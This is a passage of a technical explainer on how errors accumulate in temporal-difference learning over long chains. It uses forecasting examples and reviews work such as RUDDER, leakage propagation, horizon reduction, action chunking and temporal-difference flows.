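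Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) argue in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay of the reward. They prove that if all estimates start at zero, the first change to an estimate N links from the reward is α^N times the reward, where α is the step size. With 120 links and a step size of 0.1, that change is 10⁻¹²⁰ times the reward.

A correction can start with a tiny change without taking exponentially long overall. In the coin-toss calculation the first change is just as small, yet half the effect arrives after about N/α passes, which is N²/α single updates, or 144,000 for the 120 forecasts. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that earlier work had proved that correction is exponentially slow for a step size of 1/i at the i-th update. For a fixed step size on one repeated path, they report growth faster than the square of the delay.

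A shrinking step size greatly slows the spread of the outcome's effect along the chain. If the coin's probability of heads on toss i is 1/i, the expected number of heads grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses. Half of the outcome's effect then takes about 8,700 passes to cross ten links and about 190 million to cross twenty.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues' claim is about random paths, where each pass visits only some of the possible situations. This slows learning further, but not always exponentially. If each stage of the chain has m equally likely situations, each forecast gets an update once every m passes on average, so the wait becomes about mN/α passes. The wait grows exponentially with the delay only if the number of situations does too, as it may when the program treats every possible history as a separate situation. A network with shared parameters can need fewer passes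 than any of these figures, because an update to a late forecast also changes early forecasts that the network computes in a similar way.

The RUDDER method avoids passing the reward back step by step. It trains a network to predict the final reward from the whole sequence of events, then gives each step credit for the change in that prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the ideal credit is the change in the probability of success. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD(λ), the family of methods that Sutton tested on the random walk. But RUDDER also needs outcomes, because its network trains only on completed sequences.

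### Questions decades from resolution

For a resolved question, the delay only adds computing time, because a program can make 1,200 passes over stored records in one afternoon. Extra passes don't help when the outcome is decades away. Suppose a program forecasts every year whether a new bridge will be demolished before 1 July 2066. After ten years, the record holds ten forecasts and no outcome. One-step training can make the first nine agree with the tenth, but the record has nothing to train the tenth toward.

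Records of many such bridges may contain a few outcomes, but all of them will be demolitions, because a demolition resolves the question early as a yes, while a no cannot be recorded until 2066. In the general solution this sets u to 1 and leaves v free, so a program that always forecasts 1 has zero step residual on every record. Training with separately adjustable forecasts cannot correct for the missing noes, because every target is either a 1 or another forecast. No forecast can therefore fall below the lowest initial one, even as the years pass and most of the bridges remain standing. Outcome-only training does no better with these records, because its only labels are the demolitions.

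The missing "no" answers could come from older bridges. A bridge that opened in 1980 and was still standing in 2020 answers the same question over forty years. If the program treats a ten-year-old bridge today like a ten-year-old bridge in 1990, the older bridge's outcome can serve as the end of the new chain. The forecast for 2066 then depends on whether new bridges last as long as those built in 1980, and forecasts about the new bridges can't show whether they will.

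## How does one wrong forecast spread to the earlier ones?

A wrong forecast can spread in two ways, even in a chain that ends with a real outcome. Forecasts that use it as a target pick up its error. It can also distort forecasts in situations that only look similar, because they share parameters, and those forecasts are then targets for others.

### The sum of the later residuals

Number the forecasts in a chain from F(0) to F(H − 1), and count the outcome as F(H). Write I(t) for what the forecaster knows at step t, and p(t) for the true probability given I(t). The step residual e and the forecast error ε are

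e(t) = F(t) − E[F(t + 1) | I(t)]

ε(t) = F(t) − p(t)

If the forecaster forgets nothing, the next true probability is on average p(t), so the identity from Fujimoto and colleagues that links Bellman error to value error also holds here. Rearranged, and without the discount factor, it is

ε(t) = e(t) + E[ε(t + 1) | I(t)]

The error at one step is that step's residual plus the average error at the next step. We can replace the next error in the same way, and continue until we reach the outcome, which has no error:

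ε(t) = E[e(t) + e(t + 1) + … + e(H − 1) | I(t)]

A forecast's error equals the expected sum of the residuals from that forecast to the outcome, for any forecaster at any point in training. Xu and colleagues prove this for a chain without chance events, where each situation has only one successor and the final value is known, so the sum needs no expectation. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a version with chance events and a discount factor below 1, which makes more distant residuals count for less.

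The bridge example shows how the sum works. As before, the true probability is 0.15 in May and 0.60 in June after a good inspection, and the June forecasts are 0.20 too high whatever the inspection finds. Suppose the residuals are −0.05 in March and 0.02 in April, and that each date's residual is the same whatever news has arrived.

| Date | Forecast | Step residual | Forecast error | True probability |
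|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1 April | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1 May | 0.35 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1 June | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Each error is the sum of the residuals in its own row and the rows below. Most of the March error comes from the June residual. If a developer corrected only the March residual, the March error would rise from 0.17 to 0.22, because the March residual is negative and offsets part of the later residuals.

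Errors can also cancel when the next forecast depends on chance events. Suppose a program overreacts to news, forecasting 0.80 when the true probability is 0.70 and 0.20 when it is 0.30. If the two kinds of news are equally likely, the average next forecast is 0.50, the true probability before the news. One-step training then gives the right earlier forecast even though both later ones are wrong.

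### How far a single error travels

Suppose one forecast is stuck at the wrong value and training has brought every other residual to zero. The identity then implies that the error in any other forecast equals the stuck error multiplied by the probability that the chain will reach the stuck situation. An earlier forecast therefore has the whole error if every path from it leads through that situation, however many steps lie between them, and a tenth of the error if only a tenth of the paths do.

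In Sutton's random walk from A to G, suppose the forecast at C is stuck 0.10 too high. A walk from D has a 3/4 chance of reaching C before it ends at G, so training each forecast toward the next one makes the forecast at D 0.075 too high. The errors at E and F are 0.05 and 0.025. Half the walks from B reach C, so the error at B is 0.05. If each forecast could be adjusted separately, training only on outcomes would leave B, D, E and F correct.

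If the forecast at a point where chains cross remains wrong, all of those chains share its error. This is the reverse of the pooling benefit that Cheikhi and Russo measured.

### Residuals that cancel and residuals that lean

Usually many forecasts have small residuals, and the total depends on their signs. Xu and colleagues model the residuals as random noise across training runs. If a developer trained the same program many times, the residual at each step would average zero, with a standard deviation of σ. When the residuals at different steps are independent, their variances add, so the sum over H steps has a variance of Hσ² and a typical size of σ√H.

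Residuals that lean the same way do not cancel. If each one equals m, their sum is mH.

A program that revises its forecast every month for ten years has 120 residuals. Suppose each has size 0.002. If their signs are independent and random, the typical error in the first forecast is 0.002 × √120, or about 0.022. If they are all positive, the error is 0.002 × 120 = 0.24. For an event with a true probability of 0.50, the first forecast would typically be 0.48 or 0.52 with random signs, and 0.74 with all positive residuals. The mean squared residual is 0.000004 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

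Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, shows that if each target in a chain of D bootstrapped targets is off by at most a fixed amount, the resulting error is at most D times that amount. Jawaid presents this as a simplified model for building intuition. It leaves out sampling error and function approximation, and the same error limit may not hold for every target a deep network produces.

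Real residuals may combine random variation with a slight lean. The expected squared error is then

Hσ² + H²m²

A small lean matters more as the chain gets longer. With σ = 0.002 and a lean of 0.0002, the lean and the random part contribute equally at 100 steps. At 400 steps, the lean contributes 0.08 and the random part 0.04. Averaging the forecasts of separately trained copies of the program reduces only the random part, which four copies would halve.

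Correlation between neighbouring residuals has a similar effect over moderate distances. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between residuals one step apart, 0.81 between those two steps apart, and so on. Xu and colleagues' variance formula gives a typical error of about 0.09 after 120 steps, four times the figure for independent residuals. Over much longer chains, the error still grows with the square root of H. If neighbouring residuals tend to have opposite signs, the error can grow more slowly.

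Error can therefore grow faster than the square-root law, and in Xu and colleagues' combination-lock task the measured error grew much faster. No error accumulates when the forecasts are stored in a table with a separate entry for every situation and training fully converges, because this removes all the residuals. Xu and colleagues list three reasons why residuals persist in practice: function approximation, training that stops before convergence, and targets from an older copy of the network.

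With chance events, the square-root figure can also be too high, because a forecast's error averages the later residuals over all the paths that could follow. If each later step has ten equally likely situations with independent residuals, the typical error after 120 steps is about 0.007 instead of 0.022. A bias shared by all the situations would still produce an error of 0.24. Shared parameters make such a bias more plausible, since similar situations tend to receive similar errors.

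### Where a lean comes from

Xu and colleagues give the example of training that shrinks every value slightly toward zero, which makes every residual positive when all the rewards are negative. The same shrinkage would bias probabilities downward. If no news arrives and each forecast equals the next one divided by 1.005, the forecast made 120 steps before a correct forecast of 0.50 is only 0.27.

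Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates also introduces an upward bias. Many reinforcement-learning methods build their targets from the action with the highest estimated value, and the program has often overestimated that value. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.50, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low. The higher estimate is 0.52 three times in four and 0.48 the rest of the time, so it averages 0.51. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, warn that repeated updates can turn such small local errors into large inconsistencies over long distances. A program that only forecasts events has no actions to choose between, so it avoids this source of error.

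A forecaster may also revise its beliefs in a predictable direction. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a measure of this for language models. Under the martingale property, the expected revision should be zero whatever the current belief, so the measure tests how far the current belief predicts the direction of the revision. The paper calls a violation "belief entrenchment", since it means that the model's updates depend on its prior views as well as on new evidence.

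Testing each forecast level separately matters because opposite biases can cancel in an overall average. Suppose forecasts of 0.70 rise by 0.002 a month on average, while forecasts of 0.30 fall by 0.002. If the program makes both equally often, its average revision is zero. But a question that starts at 0.70 will probably stay high for some time, so its residuals will keep the same sign and add up.

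This kind of test needs many revisions. If news typically moves a forecast by 0.05 a month, the average of n revisions has a standard error of 0.05/√n. Detecting a bias of 0.002 per revision with a standard error of 0.001 takes 2,500 revisions, or about 21 complete chains of 120 monthly revisions.

### Why the limits of 0 and 1 do not correct the error

A probability must be between 0 and 1, so if the true probability is p, the forecast's error must be between −p and 1 − p. A bias that shifts the forecast by 0.002 in the same direction at each revision can therefore continue for at most 500 revisions. Reinforcement-learning critics often estimate values that have no such limits.

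The limit stops the error from growing but does not reduce it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.10 and no news arrives. The last forecast is 0.01 too high, and each earlier one is 0.01 above the one after it until the forecasts reach 1. The last forecast is then 0.11, the one before it is 0.12, and the forecast 90 steps before the outcome is 1. In a chain of 120, the 30 forecasts before that one are also 1, because they can't go any higher. These 30 are wrong by 0.90, but each equals the next forecast, so their residuals are zero and one-step training leaves them unchanged. They can improve only after training has corrected the later forecasts, where the residuals are not zero.

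### Errors that cross a wall

A table can bring every residual to zero, but a network may have to give in-between forecasts for situations that look alike and have different values. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when those forecasts become targets for other forecasts. They named the problem "leakage propagation".

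In their test, a simulated agent moved through a flat space with walls, taking steps of fixed length in random directions. It received a reward whenever it entered a small circular zone. A neural network had to predict the total discounted reward from each location, with a discount factor of 0.99. The network received only the agent's two coordinates, so its inputs for two points on opposite sides of a thin wall were almost identical, even if one point was close to the reward and the other had no route to it.

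Penedones and colleagues trained the network on 100 walks of up to 2,000 steps. They simulated 1,000 walks from each point on a grid to get nearly exact values for comparison. The training data came from the same random walk whose values the network had to predict, so a mismatch between training data and task could not explain the errors.

One map had two rooms completely separated by a wall, with a reward only in the lower room, so the true value everywhere in the upper room was zero. Outcome-only training overestimated values in a narrow strip of the upper room beside the wall. TD learning overestimated them across a much larger part of that room, and it also seemed to underestimate values in the lower room. On an S-shaped map, TD learning overestimated values in the middle corridor, where the true values were close to zero, because errors spread across the walls on both sides.

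The difference comes from the targets. Both methods used a smooth function that could not easily change abruptly at the wall, so both made errors there. With outcome-only training, the targets for a location far from the wall are still its own observed rewards. TD learning instead uses the forecast at the next location as the target, so the overestimate near the wall spreads back into the room along walks that come close to it.

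Penedones and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network's inputs. They used their knowledge of the S-shaped map to move points on opposite sides of a wall far apart before giving the coordinates to the network. The forecasts from TD learning then changed sharply at the walls, and their error fell greatly. Because the walks and rewards were unchanged, this is good evidence that the similarity of the inputs caused the leakage.

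Penedones and colleagues also tried to learn a transformation from the walks. One version trained a network to estimate how many steps apart two locations were, and another described each location by the average discounted position of the walks that started there. Both generally reduced TD learning's error, though by less than the hand-made transformation. The average positions had to come from complete walks, because learning them by TD would have introduced the same leakage. The researchers did not claim that these methods would work with more complex inputs, where a learned transformation might discard important information.

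In forecasting, the equivalent of the wall would be a small difference in the evidence that greatly changes the probability. Two bridges might have nearly identical records, except that an inspector noted a cracked support on one of them. If the program gives both bridges similar forecasts, outcome-only training still fits the forecasts for earlier situations to their real outcomes, but one-step training passes the mistaken forecast back to every situation that leads to it.

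### A formula for the leakage

Penedones and colleagues also solved a simple case exactly, a random walk on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. From any position above 0, the walk moves up by one with probability p, which is less than 0.5, and down by one with probability q = 1 − p. From 0 it always moves to 1. All rewards are zero, so the correct value is zero everywhere. The estimated value at position 0 is fixed at α, which represents a compromise with situations on the other side of a wall.

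One-step training settles when each value above position 0 equals the discounted average of its neighbours:

v(s) = γ[p·v(s + 1) + q·v(s − 1)]

We can look for a solution in which a fixed fraction r of the error survives each step, so that v(s) = α·r^s. In this formula α is the stuck error and r is a ratio, not the step size and reward of the update rule. Substituting it into the equation and dividing by α·r^(s − 1) gives

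pγr² − r + qγ = 0

This has two solutions. The larger is above 1 and would make the values grow without limit, which can't happen if training starts from bounded values. The smaller is

r = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ)

The table shows the result for p = 0.4.

| Discount factor γ | Fraction surviving each step, r | Error left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.956 | 64% |
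| 1 | 1 | 100% |

With γ = 1, the setting for probabilities, the error does not decay. This agrees with the earlier rule that the share of an error that arrives equals the probability of reaching its source. Because p is below 0.5, the chain drifts toward 0 and is certain to reach it eventually from any starting point. With a smaller γ, the error shrinks over the many steps because each one multiplies it by γ.

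The 100% figure assumes a chain that never ends. In Sutton's random walk, γ is also 1, but some walks reach a real outcome before the stuck forecast, so only part of the error spreads to earlier forecasts. For a program that forecasts real events, the amount that spreads therefore depends on how many questions resolve without first passing through a situation the program misjudges.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had already proved an upper limit on TD learning's error, but Penedones and colleagues pointed out that this limit does not determine whether leakage occurs. Their solution shows that leakage must occur in this chain whenever γ is above zero. Training only on outcomes would set every value except the stuck one to zero.

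### Matching levels and matching differences

TD learning accepts this spread of error because it gives weight to the differences between successive values as well as to the values themselves. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, made this precise for a special class of chains. In these chains, the average TD update performs gradient descent on

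γ × D + (1 − γ) × M

where

M = Σ μ(s)·ε(s)²

D = ½ Σ μ(s)·P(s, s′)·[ε(s′) − ε(s)]²

μ(s) is the long-run share of time the chain spends in situation s, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. M measures whether the values are at the right level. D measures whether the differences between successive values are right, so it is zero if every value is wrong by the same amount.

In a chain that alternates between two situations, with γ = 0.99, if both values are 0.20 too high, M is 0.04 and D is zero, so the loss is 0.0004. If one value is 0.20 too high and the other is correct, M and D are both 0.02, so the loss is 0.02, fifty times as large. If one value stays 0.20 too high, the loss is lowest when the other is 0.198 too high.

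The same conflict explains the decay formula. Minimising M alone would set every value except the stuck one to zero. Minimising D alone would set them all to α, because the true values are all equal and equal estimates have the right differences. The curve α·r^s is a compromise between the two, and it gets flatter as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1, Ollivier's loss contains only D, so it does not determine the overall level of the values, although in a chain of forecasts that ends, the outcomes do.

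Even without an overall shift, the errors can be large while D is small. In Ollivier's example, a random walk around a loop of n situations, an error that changes gradually around the loop can be larger than the typical difference between neighbours by a factor proportional to n.

Ollivier's result requires the chain to be reversible, which means that in the long run it moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s:

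μ(s)·P(s, s′) = μ(s′)·P(s′, s)

Gradient descent on D would adjust both values in each pair, whereas the TD update adjusts only the earlier one. In a reversible chain, every pair occurs equally often in both orders, so the missing adjustments match the ones TD learning makes. The random walks between the walls meet this condition, but Ollivier calls it restrictive because every possible move must also be possible in reverse.

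Forecasts of real events do not meet this condition, because the bridge program never moves from 1 June back to 1 May or loses the evidence it gained in between. Ollivier's loss can therefore illustrate the conflict in TD learning, but the program does not minimise that loss when it trains on such a chain.

*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) does not require reversibility when values are linear in the parameters. It shows that the average TD update need not follow the gradient of a similar loss, but makes as much progress as the gradient would toward the point where training settles. This helps explain why training converges, but it does not guarantee that the final forecasts are accurate, because the loss measures distance from the values that TD learning eventually reaches, and those may be wrong.

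Liu and Olshevsky also found that TD learning has more difficulty with the overall level of the values than with the differences between them. As γ approaches 1, their upper limit on the error in the differences stays bounded, while the unavoidable error in the average value grows. They proposed using the observed rewards to estimate the average separately, then shifting all the values to match it. For probabilities, a similar correction would use the share of questions that resolved as yes, but it could not fix an error that affects only some kinds of question.

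### Leakage when time runs only forwards

Leakage can occur even in a chain that only moves forwards and has a discount factor γ of 1, as Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues (2019) demonstrated in *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates*. Their chain starts in one situation and moves at random to one of k others. Some of these lead to a situation b₁ and the rest to b₂. Both lead to the same final situation, where a random reward arrives, so the expected reward is the same from every situation.

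When each situation has its own value, outcome-only training has k times the variance of TD learning at each intermediate situation. Only about n/k chains pass through each of these situations, while TD learning pools the rewards from all n chains.

If the program can't represent the correct value at b₁, TD learning copies the error to every intermediate situation that leads to b₁, and more data doesn't remove it. Outcome-only training doesn't use the forecast at b₁, so its error in those situations keeps falling with more data. In simulations, TD learning was still more accurate with few chains, but outcome-only training became more accurate as the number of chains grew.

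Outcome-only training can need many chains before it becomes the more accurate method. Suppose there are ten intermediate situations, the outcome is yes half the time, and the forecast at b₁ is stuck 0.05 too high. For a situation that leads to b₁, outcome-only training has a typical error of √(10 × 0.25/n), where n is the total number of chains. This equals 0.05 when n is 1,000, or about 100 chains through each intermediate situation. With fewer chains, the error from random outcomes is larger than the error passed back from b₁.

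Penedones and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their walled maps, where TD learning did better with few walks and outcome-only training did better with many. On four Atari games, where the network received images of the screen, TD learning did well at every amount of data they tried. They suggest that with such complex inputs, outcome-only training may need an extremely large number of games to overtake TD learning. Leakage is therefore a drawback of one-step training, but it does not alone make outcome-only training the better choice.

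Their adaptive method tries to detect leakage separately in each situation. It trains three networks on complete outcomes and calculates a 95% interval from the spread of their predictions. If the one-step target falls inside the interval, the method uses that target; otherwise, it uses the interval's midpoint. Averaged over six maps and the four games, the method did better than TD learning or outcome-only training alone.

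If the interval doesn't contain the true value, the method can replace a good target with a bad one. If the interval is very wide, as it may have been in the Atari games, nearly every one-step target passes the check. The interval comes from completed chains, so a forecaster can use this check on an unresolved question only if similar questions have already resolved.

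## Do measured errors grow with chain length, and does shortening the chain help?

The sum of the later residuals can grow in proportion to the chain length, with its square root, or hardly at all. To find out which happens in practice, an experimenter needs a task with long chains and known true values.

### The combination lock

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built such a task, the combination lock, in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. It has H situations in a row, with two possible actions in each. The correct action moves the program one place forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the program reaches the end. There is no discounting, so the true value of a situation is minus the number of steps left. The correct actions are random, and neighbouring situations have unrelated binary codes, so a neural network has to memorise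 the correct action for each situation.

The researchers compared two kinds of target. The one-step target was the next reward plus the network's highest estimate for the next situation. The other target added up 64 recorded rewards before it used the network's estimate. This is an n-step target with n = 64:

target = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(situation n steps later)

For a forecaster, the rewards before the outcome are all zero, so an n-step target is the forecast made n revisions later. One-step and n-step targets lead to the same correct values on the lock. But in a lock with 4,096 situations, information from the end has to cross 4,096 links with one-step targets and only 64 with 64-step targets.

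Park and colleagues trained both versions for five million updates on locks with 256 to 4,096 situations, giving each version the data that suited it best. As the locks got longer, the one-step version's success at opening them fell faster than the other's. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, which increased with distance from the end of the lock. The sum of residuals implies this, since similar gaps at each link add up to a larger error when there are more links.

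Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower-changing targets improved one-step training little or not at all. The 64-step version did much better with the default network. Park and colleagues acknowledge that one-step training might still succeed with a much larger network and a very low learning rate, but they conclude that it scales poorly with chain length because it may need an impractical amount of computing.

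### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues also tested whether more data would solve the problem on four simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, two button puzzles and steering a humanoid through a large maze. They used up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all four tasks, and success rates often levelled off far below 100%. The same methods generally improved with more data on easier versions with fewer buttons or only two cubes.

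On the hard tasks, a network 35 times larger helped somewhat but did not solve them. Training five times longer helped only in the maze. Park and colleagues also removed the stop-gradient, so that training adjusted both the earlier forecast and the later forecast used as its target, and this version achieved almost nothing.

With the same network, targets of 25 or 50 steps gave substantially better results than one-step targets on many of the tasks. In the maze, a method that learned from recorded futures without bootstrapping also did much better than the standard TD methods.

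These tasks measure success rather than value error, and some of the failures came from a separate difficulty, that of choosing actions over a long task. After the first million training steps on a dataset of a billion recorded steps, the method with longer targets had a 0% success rate with the eight cubes. A method that learned no values, and only imitated recorded actions using intermediate goals, reached 20%. A program that only forecasts events doesn't face this difficulty, because it doesn't choose actions.

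### Why the error rose a thousandfold

Xu and colleagues ran a modified version of the lock experiment with 512 to 4,096 situations. They measured the root-mean-square error over all situations and actions after a million updates. With one-step targets and clean data, the error rose by three orders of magnitude as the lock became eight times longer. With 64-step targets, the error did not grow this way.

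The square-root law predicts a much smaller rise. If the training loss stays the same, a chain eight times longer should have √8, or about 2.8, times the error. If the residuals are all biased in the same direction, it should have eight times the error. The values in the longest lock also span a range eight times as wide, so each residual might be eight times larger. The total rise would then be 23-fold for random residuals and 64-fold for biased ones, still far less than a thousandfold.

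The identity behind the law is exact, so if the error at the start rises a thousandfold while the number of residuals rises eightfold, the average residual must have grown about 125-fold. But the law relies on the assumption that the size of the residuals doesn't depend on H. Xu and colleagues do not report the training loss on the lock or explain the gap between the law and the measurements.

One possible explanation is that training on the longest lock had not finished. The targets come from an older copy of the network, which moves a small fraction of the way toward the current network after each update. Park and colleagues set this fraction to 0.005 on their lock, and Xu and colleagues list the same figure for their main robot experiments. If Xu and colleagues also used it on their lock, the copy would limit how fast correct values could spread along the chain, however quickly the network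 learned. With 0.005 as the step size, the coin-toss formula for the spread of an outcome gives about 200 updates per link, so 512 links would take about 100,000 updates and 4,096 links about 820,000 of the million available.

Real networks don't fit their targets perfectly after each update, so correct values would spread more slowly. Suppose they spread half as fast. After a million updates, they would have reached the last 2,500 situations in the longest lock, and all the earlier ones would still have values of about −2,500. The value at the start would be about 1,600 too high, and so would the value of every wrong action, because wrong actions lead back to the start. The root-mean-square error would be about 1,200. The shortest lock would have finished training after about 205,000 updates. If its remaining error was about 1, the error would grow roughly a thousandfold from the shortest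 lock to the longest.

The training loss could stay small throughout, because it compares the network with a lagging copy of itself. With 64-step targets, the longest lock has only 64 links, and correct values could pass through them in about 13,000 updates.

This calculation offers only a conjectural explanation of Xu and colleagues' result. If the explanation is right, much of the thousandfold rise reflects slow training and would disappear with more updates, which a longer run could test. It is less likely to explain the value errors that Park and colleagues measured, because their networks trained for five times as long.

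### When the recorded actions are wrong

The clean lock suits long targets because it has no chance events and every recorded continuation is correct, so adding up 64 rewards introduces neither noise nor bias. Xu and colleagues then corrupted the data by replacing some recorded actions with wrong ones. Each of the 63 actions after the first in a window had a 0.2% to 2.2% chance of being wrong, which left 88% to 25% of windows clean.

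Corruption did not affect one-step training, because its target uses the best action in the next situation, regardless of what the record contains. The error of 64-step training rose sharply even at the lowest level of corruption. Each mistake on this task sends the program back to the start, so a program that makes a mistake on one step in 500 needs about 1.8 million steps, on average, to get through 4,096 situations. The 64-step targets push the values toward this program's values, although the correct value at the start is −4,096.

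Xu and colleagues express the trade-off in an approximate formula for the squared error at the start of a chain:

(H/n)·L + (1 − 1/n)²·H²·A²

L is the mean squared residual for n-step targets, and A is the average value lost by following a recorded action instead of the action the program would have chosen. A larger n means fewer links in the chain, which reduces the first term but increases the second. The second term is zero with one-step targets.

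Their method, Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning, decides at each recorded action whether to extend the target. It draws several alternative actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and uses the network to estimate the value of each, along with that of the recorded action. If the recorded action scores at least as high as the best alternative, the target continues through it. Otherwise, the target stops there and uses the network's estimate. On the lock, this method had a lower error than both one-step and 64-step training at every length.

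On six robot tasks, the method had an average success rate of 74%. The best version without this check used 8-step targets and averaged 49%. Of the method's targets, 77% covered one step, 17% covered two and 6% covered three or more. None went beyond six steps, although 16 were available. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method works by choosing which targets to extend, not by extending them far.

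Chance alone would give almost the same target lengths. The method compared each recorded action with four alternatives. If the recorded action were typically no better or worse than the others, it would rank first one time in five, and 80% of targets would cover one step, 16% two and 4% more. Xu and colleagues do not report a version that extended a random fifth of the targets, which would show how much it matters which targets are extended. They did show that removing the check and always using the longest available target gave the worst average result.

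They also found that longer targets did worse on a second set of eight robot tasks, with 200-step targets trailing 100-step targets on seven. Their own method, which chooses actions in blocks of 25, had an average success rate of 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets, but they trained each method only once per task.

### Counting the links

Action chunking also avoids the bias from recorded actions. The critic estimates the value of a sequence of h actions as a single decision, so the recorded rewards come from exactly the actions it is valuing. Song, Park and Lee (2026) explain in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* that the accumulated error then scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and chunks of five actions, this factor falls from 100 to about 20. As γ approaches 1, the reduction approaches a factor of h, but both expressions grow without limit. In a chain of probabilities,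 γ is 1, so the number of links has to replace these expressions.

Jawaid's limit, the number of links times the largest error ε that each can add, already works this way. It also applies to programs that choose intermediate goals and then work out how to reach each one. If goals are c steps apart, a task of T steps has T/c links between goals and c links within each stretch. Grouping actions into chunks of k reduces the links within each stretch to c/k. For a task of 4,096 steps, with the same ε for every link, the limits are as follows.

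| Arrangement | Links | Error limit |
|---|---|---|
| One-step targets | 4,096 | 4,096ε |
| Chunks of 16 actions | 256 | 256ε |
| Goals every 64 steps | 64 + 64 | 128ε |
| Goals every 256 steps, chunks of 16 actions | 16 + 16 | 32ε |

The assumption that a long link adds no more error than a short one is weak. A critic that values 16 actions at once must learn about many more possible inputs, and a target 256 steps away may depend on far more chance events.

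Chunking also commits the program to several actions in advance, so it can't react to what happens during the chunk. In a simple grid world, Song and colleagues added noise to the targets to imitate a neural network's errors. One-step training produced large errors far from the goal. Chunked training spread the values quickly but settled on wrong values at some intermediate positions, because the best route required the program to change course within a chunk.

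Their solution is to train a one-step critic with a weak pull toward a chunked one. They derive an upper limit on the one-step critic's squared error, which shows how weak the pull has to be. With γ = 0.99, a pull with 1% of the weight of the one-step loss halves the part of the limit that comes from accumulated noise, but adds a quarter of the chunked critic's squared error. At 10%, the noise part falls to about a twelfth of its original size, but the added part rises to 83% of the chunked critic's squared error. The limit also includes a third term for the interaction between the two parts.

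The derivation doesn't require the guide to use chunks. A forecaster trained only on outcomes could therefore guide one trained on its own later forecasts, although Song and colleagues did not test this.

### Models that predict future situations

The experiments closest to pure forecasting train a model to predict where a process will be at some later time while the program that chooses the actions stays fixed, so the targets involve no search for the best action. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020) described an early model of this kind, which generates a possible future situation directly, without simulating the steps in between.

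The model predicts a random number of steps ahead. After each step, the process continues with probability γ, so the average distance is 1/(1 − γ) steps, known as the effective horizon. With probability 1 − γ, the training target is the real next situation in the record. Otherwise, it is a sample from the model's own prediction, made from that next situation. With an effective horizon of 100, 99% of the model's targets are therefore samples from its own predictions.

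Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Difference Flows*, report that earlier models of this kind struggled to predict beyond 20 to 50 steps. They trained several versions with effective horizons of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 on a simulated maze task. They then used the predictions to estimate the total reward from a situation and compared the estimates with real runs. The simpler versions' error rose steeply with the horizon, while the improved versions' error stayed roughly constant. At a horizon of 100, the improved versions' mean squared error was nearly four orders of magnitude lower.

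Both kinds generate a situation by gradually transforming random noise into it. In the simpler versions, an older copy of the model generates a finished situation, and the new model learns a fresh path to it from new noise. In the improved versions, the new model learns to move in the same direction as the older copy at each point along the older copy's path. Farebrother and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the flow-based versions would all converge to the same correct predictions. However, the simpler method adds variance to each update. This variance comes from the model's own random samples rather than the data, and its weight grows with γ.

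With an effective horizon of 100, the flow-based versions had the following mean squared errors in estimated value across all the tasks in each group.

| Simulated system | Simpler version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a maze | 356 | 9 |
| Two-legged walker | 225 | 28 |
| Four-legged robot | 525 | 142 |
| Running cheetah | 229 | 135 |

Two methods with the same horizon and the same one-step bootstrapping can therefore have very different errors. The chain length determines how many times error can enter, and the training method influences how much enters each time.

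The rise in the simpler versions' error may also exaggerate the problem for probabilities. Farebrother and colleagues estimated total reward by multiplying the average reward over the predicted situations by the effective horizon, a step that forecasting a probability doesn't involve. Because of this multiplication, the same mistake in the average produces 400 times as much squared error at a horizon of 100 as at a horizon of 5.

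Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) then shortened the chain in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*. Their model learns predictions for many horizons and uses shorter ones to build longer ones. It jumps ahead by generating a situation with a short-horizon prediction, then bootstraps from its long-horizon prediction there. With an effective horizon of 200, ordinary one-step training passes through an average of 199 bootstraps before it reaches a real situation. Jumps with an effective horizon of 50 reduce this to about three long-horizon bootstraps, although the short-horizon predictions still depend on a chain of about 49.

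The researchers measured the distance between generated and real future situations at an effective horizon of 200. For one of the two controllers they tested, the jumps reduced this error by 28% in the largest maze but by only 4% in the smallest. On the cube tasks, the reduction was 2% to 8% for both controllers. Planning hardly improved, because the planner used predictions only 50 to 100 steps ahead, and these were already good enough.

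Jumping has its own risk, because the model makes its next prediction from a situation it generated, which may be impossible. Farebrother and colleagues therefore used jumps for only an eighth or a quarter of each batch of training data. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this risk by jumping to a real later situation in the same record.

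Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that their target is biased and that the bias grows with longer jumps. Records end early, and each comes from a single controller, whereas their model should predict what happens when controllers are mixed. Training only on recorded futures produced realistic predictions, but these never combined parts of different records. They found bootstrapping essential for combining them, and a forecaster gets the same benefit when chains cross.

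### Skipping revisions in a forecast chain

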